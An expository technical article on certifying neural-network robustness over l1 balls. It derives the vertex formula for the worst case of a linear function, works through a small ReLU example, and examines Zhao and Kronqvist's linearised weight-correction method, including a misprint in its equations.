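# Worst-case linear bounds over l1 balls for neural networks

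## What an l1 robustness guarantee has to show

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For many trained networks, a small, carefully chosen change to the input flips the prediction, and sometimes the change is too faint for a person to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Robustness certification means proving that no change below a stated size can flip the prediction for a particular input.

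Worst-case linear bounds are among the least computationally demanding tools in that field. They replace the network near the input with a linear function, whose lowest value over a simple set can be found without a search. If the set is an l1 ball (all inputs whose absolute coordinate changes add up to at most a fixed budget), this only requires finding the largest number in a list. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, tried a bound of this kind while adjusting the weights of image classifiers to correct their mistakes on adversarial examples. However, a bound that is exact for the linear function can still be wrong for the network, and it is hard to keep the two apart without first defining what a guarantee consists of.

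### Scores and margins

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, and w for the network's weights, meaning every number that training adjusts. The score of class i is then f_i(x; w). Let y be the correct class and j any rival. The margin against j is

m_j(x; w) = f_y(x; w) − f_j(x; w).

A positive margin means that the correct class scores higher than the rival class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the prediction is right when all nine are positive.

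A robustness guarantee extends this from one input to a whole set of inputs by requiring every margin to stay positive at every point of the set. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) states that the network is robust if and only if the smallest margin, over all rivals and all points of the ball, is above zero. Evaluations apply the same rule to lower bounds on the margins. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an image counts as certified at a given radius only if the lower bounds against all other classes are positive. Zhao and Kronqvist's constraints require the correct score to lead by at least a small constant, such as 0.00001, which rules out ties.

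What a guarantee shows depends on whether y is the class the network predicts or the correct class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, defines a certificate relative to the predicted class. Such a certificate shows that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong at x may stay wrong throughout the ball. Here y is the correct class, so a guarantee covers both stability and correctness, but it needs a label, which test sets have and inputs in deployment usually lack.

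### Three balls and what fits inside them

The remaining choice is the set of inputs the guarantee covers. Let v be the change to the input, with coordinates v1 to vd. Its l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values |v1| + … + |vd|, its l2 norm is its ordinary length, and its l-infinity norm is the largest single |vk|. The ball of radius ε around x holds every input whose change from x has norm at most ε. In the plane, the l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes through x, the l2 ball is a disc, and the l-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. In d dimensions, the l1 ball has only 2d corners, each reached by moving one coordinate of x up or down by ε, while the l-infinity ball has 2 to the power d. For the small colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072, the l1 ball has 6,144 corners, and the number of corners of the l-infinity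 ball is 925 digits long.

These shapes correspond to different attackers. Under an l-infinity limit the attacker may alter every pixel at once, though none by more than ε. Under an l1 limit the attacker has a total budget, and can pour all of it into one pixel or spread it thinly. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) works out the best move against a linear approximation of the loss: for l-infinity it shifts every entry by the same amount, and for l1 it shifts only one entry or a few, those where the loss is most sensitive. *Mind the box* (2021) makes the case for caring about l1 on similar grounds. Changes of this sort leave most of the image untouched, and so should not alter the decision. (Pixels also have a fixed range, so part of an l1 ball may consist of points that are not images at all.)

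The l1 ball of radius r lies inside the l2 ball of radius r, which lies inside the l-infinity ball of radius r, because no single |vk| can exceed the l2 norm of v, and the l2 norm cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values. To contain the whole l-infinity ball of radius r, an l1 ball needs a radius of at least d times r, because a corner of the l-infinity ball changes all d coordinates by r and so has an l1 norm of d times r. To contain the l2 ball of radius r, it needs a radius of at least √d times r.

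The l-infinity ball of radius r contains the l1 ball of radius r, so an l-infinity certificate at radius r is also an l1 certificate at radius r. An l1 certificate at radius r gives an l-infinity certificate only at radius r/d, where d is the input dimension. This loss is severe on CIFAR-10, where researchers commonly test at an l1 radius of 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *S2O* (2026) still uses that radius, along with l-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255. An l1 certificate at 12 gives an l-infinity radius of 12/3072, or about 0.004, which is roughly one brightness step out of 255. Covering 8/255 would take an l1 radius of about 96. Converting to l2 loses less, but the loss is still substantial. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) calculates that an l1 certificate of 4 implies an l2 radius of about 0.072, around half of the 0.141 at which that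 paper measures l2 robustness directly.

So at the usual radii, neither the l1 ball nor the l-infinity ball contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, note that this happens whenever the l1 radius lies strictly between the l-infinity radius and d times that radius. In their experiments on normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples from an l1 attack fell inside the l-infinity ball, and none from an l-infinity attack fell inside the l1 ball. An l1 guarantee therefore needs a separate proof.

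If a linear classifier is robust in both an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball, it is also robust in their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both, because a flat decision boundary cannot cut into the hull without cutting into one of the balls. With an l1 radius of 12 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the hull contains an l2 ball of radius about 0.6, while the union of the two balls contains one of radius only about 0.22. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (2021) bases a training method on this inference, which it describes as valid for a linear classifier and "at least plausible" for a ReLU network.

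### The example network, its gradients and its tangent

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes the function relu(t) = max(0, t). It is on when t is positive and off otherwise. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with this function. On a set of inputs where no ReLU switches between on and off, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Such a set is called a linear region, and the input space splits into finitely many of them.

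A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. The correct class has the score relu(2x1 + x2), and its only rival has the score 4 relu(2x2 − 1). The single margin is

m(x) = relu(2x1 + x2) − 4 relu(2x2 − 1),

and the input of interest, the centre of the ball, is (1, 0). There 2x1 + x2 equals 2, so that ReLU is on and contributes 2. The other has 2x2 − 1 = −1, so it is off and contributes nothing. The margin at the centre is 2.

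The input gradient measures how fast the margin changes as each input coordinate changes, with the weights fixed. Near (1, 0), the rival's ReLU is off and the margin is 2x1 + x2, so the input gradient is (2, 1). Lowering x1 therefore reduces the margin twice as fast as lowering x2. This gradient does not reflect the rival's score, which stays at zero until x2 passes 1/2 and then rises steeply.

The gradient with respect to the weights instead lists how fast the margin changes with each weight while the input stays fixed. In the example, the correct class's score is relu(a·x1 + b·x2), with a = 2 and b = 1. At the centre, the margin changes at rate x1 = 1 as a moves and at rate x2 = 0 as b moves. Small changes to the weights inside the rival's ReLU have no effect, because that ReLU is off. The weight gradient has one entry per parameter, which means approximately 180,000 entries for the larger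 network in Zhao and Kronqvist's experiments.

The ReLU has a kink at t = 0, so it has no derivative there. The usual remedy, which Zhao and Kronqvist also adopt, is to use a subgradient in place of the derivative. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines subgradients in general as the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points, along with everything between those limits. For a ReLU at its kink, any slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient.

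With a gradient in hand one can write down the first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function that agrees with the original in value and slope at a chosen point. For a function g near x0 it is

g(x0) + (x − x0) · ∇g(x0),

where ∇g is the gradient and the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. For the example network at (1, 0) this comes to 2 + 2(x1 − 1) + 1(x2 − 0), or 2x1 + x2. Add the corresponding term for the weight gradient and the approximation covers changes to the weights as well; that is the linearised margin. For the example network with its weights fixed, the approximation is perfect near the centre. At (1, 0.9) it gives 2.9, and the true margin is 2.9 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.3.

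### A failed attack, an approximate bound and a certificate

That last point lies in the l1 ball of radius 0.9 around the centre, so the example network is not robust there. Suppose someone attacked the network by following the gradient. The gradient's larger entry belongs to x1, so the attacker lowers x1 by the full 0.9 and arrives at (0.1, 0). The margin there is still positive, at 0.2, so the attack fails even though another vertex of the same ball is an adversarial example. Serious attacks take many steps from many starting points and would find that vertex easily in two dimensions. But any such search visits finitely many points, and in 3,072 dimensions those points are a vanishing share of the ball. Brau and colleagues describe the pattern this has produced over the past decade, in which a new defence withstands known attacks until stronger or merely better-tuned ones weaken it. Zhao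 and Kronqvist also rely on attacks, measuring robustness by an attacker's success rate on the grounds that exact verification is computationally intractable. Their results are best read as comparisons between networks.

An approximate bound is meant to be close to the lowest margin but is not proven to lie below it. For example, the lowest value of 2x1 + x2 over the same ball is the centre value minus the radius times the largest coefficient, or 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. This value is exact for the linear function and covers every point of the ball, which no attack does, but it is not a valid lower bound for the network. CLEVER, which Luo's survey covers, is another kind of approximate bound. It samples gradients around the input and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate how steep the network can get. Luo writes that this improves tightness but "does not yield a formal certificate".

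A certificate is a proof that the margin is positive at every point of the stated set. For the example network at radius 0.5, the proof is short. The l1 ball lies inside the square where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. On that square, 2x2 − 1 is never positive, so the rival's score is zero, and 2x1 + x2 is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 throughout the ball. The true minimum over the ball is 1, so this bound is loose, but a loose bound is enough for a certificate if it is positive.

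### Complete and incomplete verifiers

At larger radii, a loose bound can fail to certify a robust network. At radius 0.7, the same method gives a score of at least 0 for the correct class and at most 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the rival. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −1.6, which does not show whether the network is robust. The network is in fact robust on this l1 ball, where its lowest margin is 0.6. Some of the gap comes from using the square, which includes (0.3, 0.7), a point with margin −0.3 that lies well outside the diamond. The rest comes from assuming that both scores can take their worst values at the same time.

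A program that follows this recipe is an incomplete verifier. As Brau and colleagues define it, a verifier either establishes that the network is robust on the ball or returns "unknown", and it is complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. Incomplete verifiers usually work on a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses the true one, so bounds computed on it also hold for the true one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the standard approaches, in which incomplete verifiers compute lower bounds on the margins with little computation, and complete ones typically use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until it can settle each one.

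For the example network at radius 0.7, one split is enough. Where x2 is at most 1/2, the rival scores zero, and the margin 2x1 + x2 has its minimum of 0.6 at (0.3, 0). Where x2 is above 1/2, the margin is 2x1 − 7x2 + 4, with a minimum of 1.1 at (1, 0.7). Both minimums are positive, so the network is robust on the ball. With n undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2 to the power n cases, and complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Programs have become faster, but hard properties often still cannot be verified on a reasonable computing budget, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

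The annual competition for these programs penalizes a wrong verdict much more than it rewards a correct one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong verdict. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bound propagation, which carries valid linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

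Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, and the results can differ when a margin is close to zero. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark built to expose such rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' results were wrong. They also trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and tried to certify 100 images for each network at an l-infinity radius of 0.007. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of certified images averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A certificate holds only for the exact weights that the verifier examined, so a network with different weights needs a new one even if its accuracy is similar.

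## Find the worst case of a linear function over an l1 ball

Over the ball of radius 0.9, the lowest value of the example network's tangent was 0.2, the centre value minus the radius times the largest coefficient. The same rule works for every linear function, in any number of dimensions. With x0 as the centre of the ball and v again as the change to the input, write the function as

h(x0 + v) = h0 + c1v1 + … + cdvd,

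where h0 is the value at the centre and c1 to cd are the coefficients. If the l1 norm of v is at most ε, the lowest value that h can take is

h0 − ε · max |ck|,

where the maximum runs over all d coordinates. This is the vertex formula. (For the highest value, replace the minus with a plus.) It is easiest to understand as a spending problem. An attacker who spends some of the budget on coordinate k lowers h at a rate of at most |ck|. That rate stays the same however much the attacker has already spent, so nothing beats putting the whole budget into the coordinate with the best rate.

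### Two proofs

One proof uses the fact that every point of the ball is a weighted average of the 2d vertices. For a point x0 + v in the ball, the vertex that moves coordinate k by ε in the same direction as vk gets weight |vk|/ε. These weights add up to the l1 norm of v divided by ε, which is at most 1. Any remaining weight is split equally between two opposite vertices, such as the ones that raise and lower x1, whose average is the centre x0. The weighted average of the vertices is then x0 + v.

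In the running example with radius 0.9, the point (0.7, 0.2) is a change of (−0.3, 0.2) from the centre. The vertex (0.1, 0) gets weight 1/3 and the vertex (1, 0.9) gets 2/9. We split the remaining 4/9 equally between (0.1, 0) and (1.9, 0). The tangent 2x1 + x2 equals 0.2 at (0.1, 0), 2.9 at (1, 0.9) and 3.8 at (1.9, 0). The weighted average of these values is 1.6, which is also the tangent's value at (0.7, 0.2).

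This works because a linear function's value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so no point of the ball has a lower value than the lowest-valued vertex. The two vertices that move coordinate k have values h0 + εck and h0 − εck, and the smallest of all 2d values is h0 − ε · max |ck|.

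*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) writes the l1 ball in this form, as the set of points x0 + εMz. The matrix M has two columns for each coordinate, one with +1 and one with −1 in that coordinate's row, and z is a list of 2d non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Any leftover weight stays on the centre, so it does not need to be split. The paper uses this form to build tighter relaxations.

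The other proof is a chain of inequalities:

c · v ≥ −(|c1||v1| + … + |cd||vd|) ≥ −max |ck| · (|v1| + … + |vd|) ≥ −ε · max |ck|.

The first inequality bounds each product below by minus its absolute value, the second replaces each |ck| with the largest one, and the third uses the limit on the l1 norm of v. This is a case of Hölder's inequality, which bounds the absolute value of the inner product of two vectors by a norm of one times the dual norm of the other.

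So far we know only that h cannot go below h0 − ε · max |ck|. To show that h reaches this bound, let s be a coordinate whose coefficient has the largest absolute value. Let vs be −ε if cs is positive and +ε if it is negative, and let every other coordinate of v be zero. Then c · v = −ε|cs|, so h equals the bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives first-order attacks on a loss function in the same way, using Hölder's inequality and a direction in which it holds with equality.

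Having both proofs is useful because the averaging argument also applies to some curved functions and Hölder's inequality also applies to balls of other shapes.

### The worst perturbation

The minimising perturbation moves the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient by the whole radius, down if the coefficient is positive and up if it is negative. Finding it takes one pass through the coefficients. Zhao and Kronqvist use this when they require a linearised constraint to hold for every input in an l1 ball. The vertex formula reduces these infinitely many constraints to one, with a safety margin of ε times the largest absolute entry of a gradient difference.

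The example network's tangent, 2x1 + x2, has a minimum of 2 − 2ε over the ball, at the vertex (1 − ε, 0), so it stays positive until ε reaches 1. More generally, a linear function with a positive centre value h0 stays positive up to the radius h0 / max |ck|. This radius is exact for the tangent but not for the network, whose margin is already negative at (1, 0.9).

Several coefficients may tie for the largest absolute value. The lowest value is the same as before, but several vertices attain it, as does every weighted average of them. For example, with coefficients (2, −2), an attacker can lower the first coordinate by ε, raise the second by ε, or do half of each. If every coefficient is zero, h is constant and every point in the ball attains the lowest value. Near-ties also matter if a program uses the perturbation as an attack. When the coefficients are 2 and 1.99, a tiny change in either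 can switch the worst vertex to a different coordinate, while the lowest value hardly changes.

An explicit worst case also helps with theory. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) uses it to study adversarial training, which fits a classifier to worst-case versions of its training inputs. The classifier is linear and has fewer training examples than input dimensions. One coordinate determines the label, and the rest are noise. Under the paper's assumptions, a classifier trained against l1 attacks puts its largest weight on the informative coordinate, so the worst-case attack changes only that coordinate. This moves the two classes closer together along the one coordinate that separates them, and the classifier learns to rely on it less. The paper proves that the error under attack then rises with the radius used in training, even though adversarial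 training is meant to reduce that error.

### Balls of other shapes

For a ball in another norm, only the number that multiplies ε changes. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector c as the largest value of |c · v| over all v whose norm is at most 1. It follows that the lowest value of h over a ball of radius ε is h0 minus ε times the dual norm of c. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. (In general, the lp and lq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.)

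| Ball | What multiplies ε | Worst change | Vertices | Lowest value of the example's tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Largest absolute coefficient | One coordinate by the whole radius | 2d | 2 − 2ε |
| l2 | Length of the coefficient vector | Straight against the coefficient vector | None, the ball is round | 2 − 2.24ε |
| l-infinity | Sum of the absolute coefficients | Every coordinate by ε, each against its coefficient's sign | 2 to the power d | 2 − 3ε |

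The lowest value falls from row to row because, at equal radius, each ball lies inside the next. The differences are small in two dimensions but can be very large in high dimensions, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread across coordinates. Suppose all 3,072 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image have the same absolute value a. An l1 attacker with a radius of 12 can lower h by 12a, and an l-infinity attacker with a radius of 8/255 can lower it by about 96a. If instead one coefficient has absolute value a and the rest are zero, the l1 attacker can still lower h by 12a, but the l-infinity attacker can lower it by only about 0.03a. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the evenly spread case to explain why adversarial examples exist, since each coordinate contributes very little but the total can exceed the margin.

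When the function is linear, the number of vertices makes no practical difference. The l-infinity ball for such an image has more vertices than any computer could list, but the signs of the coefficients identify the worst one. The number of vertices starts to matter when the function is curved, because its coefficients no longer identify the worst vertex.

### Concave and convex functions

The averaging proof works for any concave function, meaning one whose value at a weighted average of points is never below the weighted average of its values at those points. If h is concave, its value anywhere in the ball is at least some weighted average of its vertex values, and so at least the smallest of them. Its minimum over the ball is therefore at a vertex. The negative of a convex function is concave, so the same argument shows that a convex function, such as the ReLU, has its maximum over the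 ball at a vertex.

Finding that vertex may require evaluating the function at all 2d vertices of the l1 ball. This is manageable, but an l-infinity ball has 2^d vertices, which is too many to check beyond a few dozen dimensions. Singh and colleagues use the convex version inside a network. To bound the sum of a layer's outputs, they evaluate the layer at each vertex of its input set and keep the largest sum.

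For the example network, the concave version gives the exact answer at every radius below 1. The score of the correct class is relu(2x1 + x2), and the expression inside the ReLU really is linear, so the vertex formula applies to it without any approximation. Over the ball it is at least 2 − 2ε. The ReLU therefore stays on if ε is below 1, and the margin is

2x1 + x2 − 4 relu(2x2 − 1).

The margin is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave, and its lowest value over the ball is at one of the four vertices. At radius 0.8, the margins are 0.4 at (0.2, 0), 3.6 at (1.8, 0), 0.4 at (1, 0.8) and 1.2 at (1, −0.8). All four are positive, so the network is robust on the whole ball. For radii ε between 1/2 and 1, the lowest margin is either 2 − 2ε, at (1 − ε, 0), or 6 − 7ε, at (1, ε). The margin at (1, ε) reaches zero when ε is 6/7, or about 0.857, so the network is robust at every radius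 below that and at none above it.

The tangent, which leaves out the rival's score, gave a radius of 1. Evaluating the real margin at the vertices corrects this, but the evaluations are a proof only because the margin is concave on the ball. For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is concave there if every ReLU that can switch inside the ball lowers the margin when it turns on. Ordinary training does not encourage this, and a typical margin has some switching ReLUs that raise it and others that lower it.

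### Why some matrix norms are easy and others are hard

The difference between 2d and 2 to the power d vertices also comes up when computing matrix norms. The p-to-q norm of a matrix A is the largest lq norm of Ax over all x whose lp norm is at most 1. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) describes such a norm as the matrix's "maximum stretch" of a unit vector. For a network layer that multiplies its input by A, the norm limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. Computing it means maximising a convex function over the lp ball, so if the ball has vertices, the maximum is reached at one of them.

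The vertices of the l1 ball of radius 1 have +1 or −1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying A by a vertex gives one column of A, possibly with its sign flipped, so the 1-to-q norm of A is the largest lq norm of any column. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) has columns (1, 3) and (2, 1), whose l1 norms are 4 and 3, so its 1-to-1 norm is 4. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) includes this formula in a result on which matrix norms are tractable.

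For the infinity-to-1 norm, the vertices are the vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. With the same matrix, the vertex (1, 1) gives (3, 4), with an l1 norm of 7, and (1, −1) gives (−1, 2), with an l1 norm of 3. The other two vertices are the negatives of these and give the same l1 norms, so the infinity-to-1 norm is 7. When a matrix has no negative entries, as here, the all-ones vector always attains the maximum. When the entries have mixed signs, a choice of signs that increases one row's absolute value can decrease another's, and there is no obvious way to find the best vertex without searching.

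*Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) gives a short proof that this difficulty is real. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a set of points joined by edges into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The matrix A has one column per point and one row per edge. Each row has +1 in the column of one endpoint, −1 in the column of the other, and zeros elsewhere. A list x of plus and minus ones divides the points into two groups by sign. An edge between the groups then adds 2 to the l1 norm of Ax, and an edge inside a group adds nothing. The infinity-to-1 norm of A is therefore twice the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, and the norm is 4.

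Maximum cut is NP-hard, so computing the infinity-to-1 norm is NP-hard too, a result that Hendrickx and Olshevsky credit to Rohn. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within about 3% of the true value. According to *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025), approximating the norm stays NP-hard even for positive semidefinite matrices, a class on which many other problems become easier. Steinberg extended Rohn's result to every p-to-q norm with p greater than q, as *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) recounts.

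The number of vertices doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the infinity-to-infinity norm involves the same 2^d vertices and is easy to compute. Each entry of Ax is a linear function of x, so its largest absolute value over the l∞ ball is the dual norm of the corresponding row of A, which is the sum of the row's absolute entries. The infinity-to-infinity norm is the largest of these row sums. The infinity-to-1 norm instead maximizes the sum of the absolute entries of Ax, so the same x must be used for every row. Steinberg conjectured that p-to-q norms can be computed in polynomial time only when p = 1, when q = ∞, or when p = q = 2, where the problem reduces to finding an eigenvalue.

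### Safe vertices in an unsafe ball

A margin that is not concave can have its lowest value far from any vertex. Consider the margin

|x1 + x2 − 0.5| − 0.1

on the l1 ball with centre (0, 0) and radius 0.9. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, since |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t). The margin is 0.3 at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and 1.3 at (−0.9, 0) and (0, −0.9), so all four vertices are safe. But the point (0.5, 0) is also in the ball, and its margin is −0.1. In fact the margin is negative wherever x1 + x2 lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, a diagonal strip that covers one ninth of the ball's area.

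A network can fail the vertex test on a small ball and pass it on a larger ball that contains the small one. At radius 0.5, the point (0.5, 0) is a vertex, so the network fails. At radius 0.9, it passes. Passing the test therefore cannot guarantee robustness, because a network that is robust on a ball is also robust on every smaller ball around the same centre.

The vertex test fails here because the safe set, meaning the inputs with a positive margin, is not convex. The strip cuts it in two, with vertices on both sides. A convex safe set containing all the vertices would also contain all their weighted averages, which make up the whole ball. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, apply a vertex test to linear regions, which are always convex. If all 2d vertices of an l1 ball lie in one linear region, so does the whole ball, and the network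 is linear throughout it.

A better choice of test points would not fix this for ReLU networks in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the largest robust l1 radius of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of roughly ln n. A short, easily computed list of points that always revealed an unsafe ball would give such an algorithm, because running the network on that list would decide robustness in polynomial time.

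*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) distinguishes finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier, which is NP-complete, from proving that none exists, which is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it once. But unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

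Testing a network at the vertices can therefore find adversarial examples, but in general it can't prove that none exist. On the example network at radius 0.9, this attack finds the adversarial example at (1, 0.9) that following the gradient missed. On CIFAR-10, it takes 6,144 runs of the network per image. However, at the usual radius of 12, every vertex pushes a pixel value outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, so the limits on pixel values need separate treatment.

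The vertex formula gives a guarantee when applied to a linear function that provably lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) does the equivalent for a training loss, which needs an upper bound because high values are the bad case. Its method first replaces the network with a bound in which the input change appears only linearly. The worst case of that bound over an l1 ball is then a maximum over a finite set, which a computer can find exactly.

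## Linearise the margin in inputs and weights

Zhao and Kronqvist apply the vertex formula to the margin's tangent, which need not lie below the margin. They search for new weights that make the margin positive at a given input and at nearby inputs, whereas certification keeps the weights fixed and looks for the worst input. Their linear model therefore has two sets of variables, the input and the weights, and the vertex formula removes the input.

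### The smallest change that corrects given mistakes

The method starts from a trained network with weights w0 and a short list of adversarial examples made from training images. The goal is to correct every mistake on the list while changing the weights as little as possible. With u for the change in the weights, the problem is to minimise the sum of the squared entries of u, subject to

m_j(x0; w0 + u) ≥ δ

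for every adversarial example x0 and every rival class j, where δ is the small constant that rules out ties. A further constraint keeps the loss on the training data from rising. Without it, the new weights could correct ten images and spoil thousands of others.

Ideally the constraints would cover every image in an l-infinity ball around every training image that the network already classifies correctly. That would mean infinitely many constraints on more than 100,000 variables, which Zhao and Kronqvist consider intractable. They prove that some finite list of adversarial examples is enough. If the problem with that list has an optimal solution, the resulting network is robust on all of those balls. The proof relies on the scores changing no faster than some rate L. If the correct class leads by δ at a listed point, it still leads everywhere within roughly δ/L of that point, and finitely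 many such neighbourhoods cover a ball.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the list has to be. Suppose δ = 0.00001 and L = 1, with distance measured in the l-infinity norm. Each neighbourhood then has a radius of about 0.00001, and covering a ball of radius 0.1 around one 784-pixel MNIST image takes at least 10^3136 neighbourhoods. Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge that the number can be intractably large. They work from the weaker hypothesis that a few examples can improve robustness without guaranteeing it, and they use between 10 and 50 in their experiments.

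### From one adversarial example to an l1 ball

A network that barely classifies x0 correctly may still misclassify images close to it. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore consider the l1 ball of radius ε around x0 (their equation 14). Here x0 is the adversarial example, not the clean image it came from, so the ball covers images near a known mistake.

They expand each class's score to first order in the inputs and the weights together (equation 15). With v again for the change to the input, this is

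f_i(x0 + v; w0 + u) ≈ f_i(x0; w0) + u · ∇_w f_i(x0; w0) + v · ∇_x f_i(x0; w0).

Both gradients are taken at the old weights and at the centre of the ball. Subtracting the rival's expansion from the correct class's gives the linearised margin,

m(x0; w0) + u · ∇_w m(x0; w0) + v · ∇_x m(x0; w0).

Equation 16 requires this to be at least δ, although the paper writes it with the signs reversed, as rival minus correct class. If v is zero, the last term disappears, leaving the ordinary linearised constraint at x0.

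Now require the inequality for every v in the ball (equation 17). Only the last term contains v, and it is linear in v, so by the vertex formula its lowest value is −ε times the largest absolute entry of the input gradient. Writing G for that largest entry, the infinitely many inequalities reduce to one (equation 18):

m(x0; w0) + u · ∇_w m(x0; w0) − εG ≥ δ.

Zhao and Kronqvist call this a strengthened linearisation because it adds a penalty of εG to the ordinary constraint. Computing the penalty requires only the input gradient, which the backward pass for the weight gradient can also produce.

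Anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct a misprint. In equation 16 the weight change multiplies the rival's weight gradient minus the correct class's. In equations 17 and 18 it multiplies the rival's weight gradient minus itself, which is zero. Taken literally, the weights would drop out of the constraint altogether, leaving m(x0; w0) − εG ≥ δ. This is false for any rival that beats the correct class at x0, whatever the new weights are, so the optimisation problem would have no solution. The slides of a lecture, Kronqvist's *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques* (2024), print the same two formulas with the proper difference. (MIP stands for mixed-integer programming.)

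The misprint appears in both the September 2024 version of the paper and the October revision. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, because it is not in KTH's *Publications*, a list of Kronqvist's journal and conference papers with entries up to 2024.

### Solving for the new weights

Every linearised constraint is a linear inequality in u, and the objective is a sum of squares, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The constraint on the training loss ℓ is also linearised, to u · ∇_w ℓ(w0) ≤ 0, so to first order the loss cannot rise.

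With one adversarial example and one rival, and no active constraint on the loss, the solution is short enough to write down. The smallest u that satisfies the strengthened constraint points along the weight gradient of the margin, and its length is

(δ + εG − m(x0; w0)) / ‖∇_w m(x0; w0)‖,

where the double bars denote ordinary length. The margin in the numerator is negative, because the network gets x0 wrong. A larger ε makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction.

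The tangent is accurate only near w0, and Zhao and Kronqvist warn that the solution of the first quadratic program can be worse than the original network. They therefore linearise all the constraints again at the new weights, add the resulting inequalities to the program, and solve it again. Each added inequality is called a cut because it removes part of the space of weights. The idea comes from Kelley's cutting-plane method of 1960, which was designed for convex constraints. When a constraint is convex, a tangent cut never removes a point that satisfies it, so adding cuts can only improve the description of the permitted set. A network's margin is not concave in its weights, so a cut can remove weights that satisfy the constraint. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore do not guarantee that the method converges.

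Each round adds 450 cuts to the program, from fifty adversarial examples with nine rival classes each, and the loss adds one more. The twentieth program therefore has 9,020 constraints, which is still few compared with the 162,710 weights of the larger MNIST network. For the CIFAR-10 network, holding 80% of the weights in each layer fixed speeds up the calculation. The optimisation then runs over the remaining weights and all the bias terms.

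Early solutions tend to overshoot. After each round the algorithm therefore also keeps nine intermediate networks, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the way from the original weights to the new ones. After 20 rounds there are 201 candidates, counting the original. The algorithm scores each candidate on its training loss and on its total violation, which adds up how far the correct class trails its strongest rival over all the adversarial examples that the network still gets wrong. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the candidate with the lowest value of

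ω · loss + (1 − ω) · violation.

When ω = 0, the selection depends only on the violation. The violation is computed with the real network rather than its tangent, which is a useful safeguard, but only at the adversarial examples and not over the l1 balls around them.

### A penalty that ignores the new weights

G is the largest entry of the input gradient at the old weights. It is constant within a cut, and the lecture slides label the whole penalty a "small constant". Suppose one set of new weights halves the margin's sensitivity to the input and another doubles it, while both give the same linearised margin at x0. The strengthened constraint treats them identically, even though the first network is much safer than the second on the l1 ball around x0.

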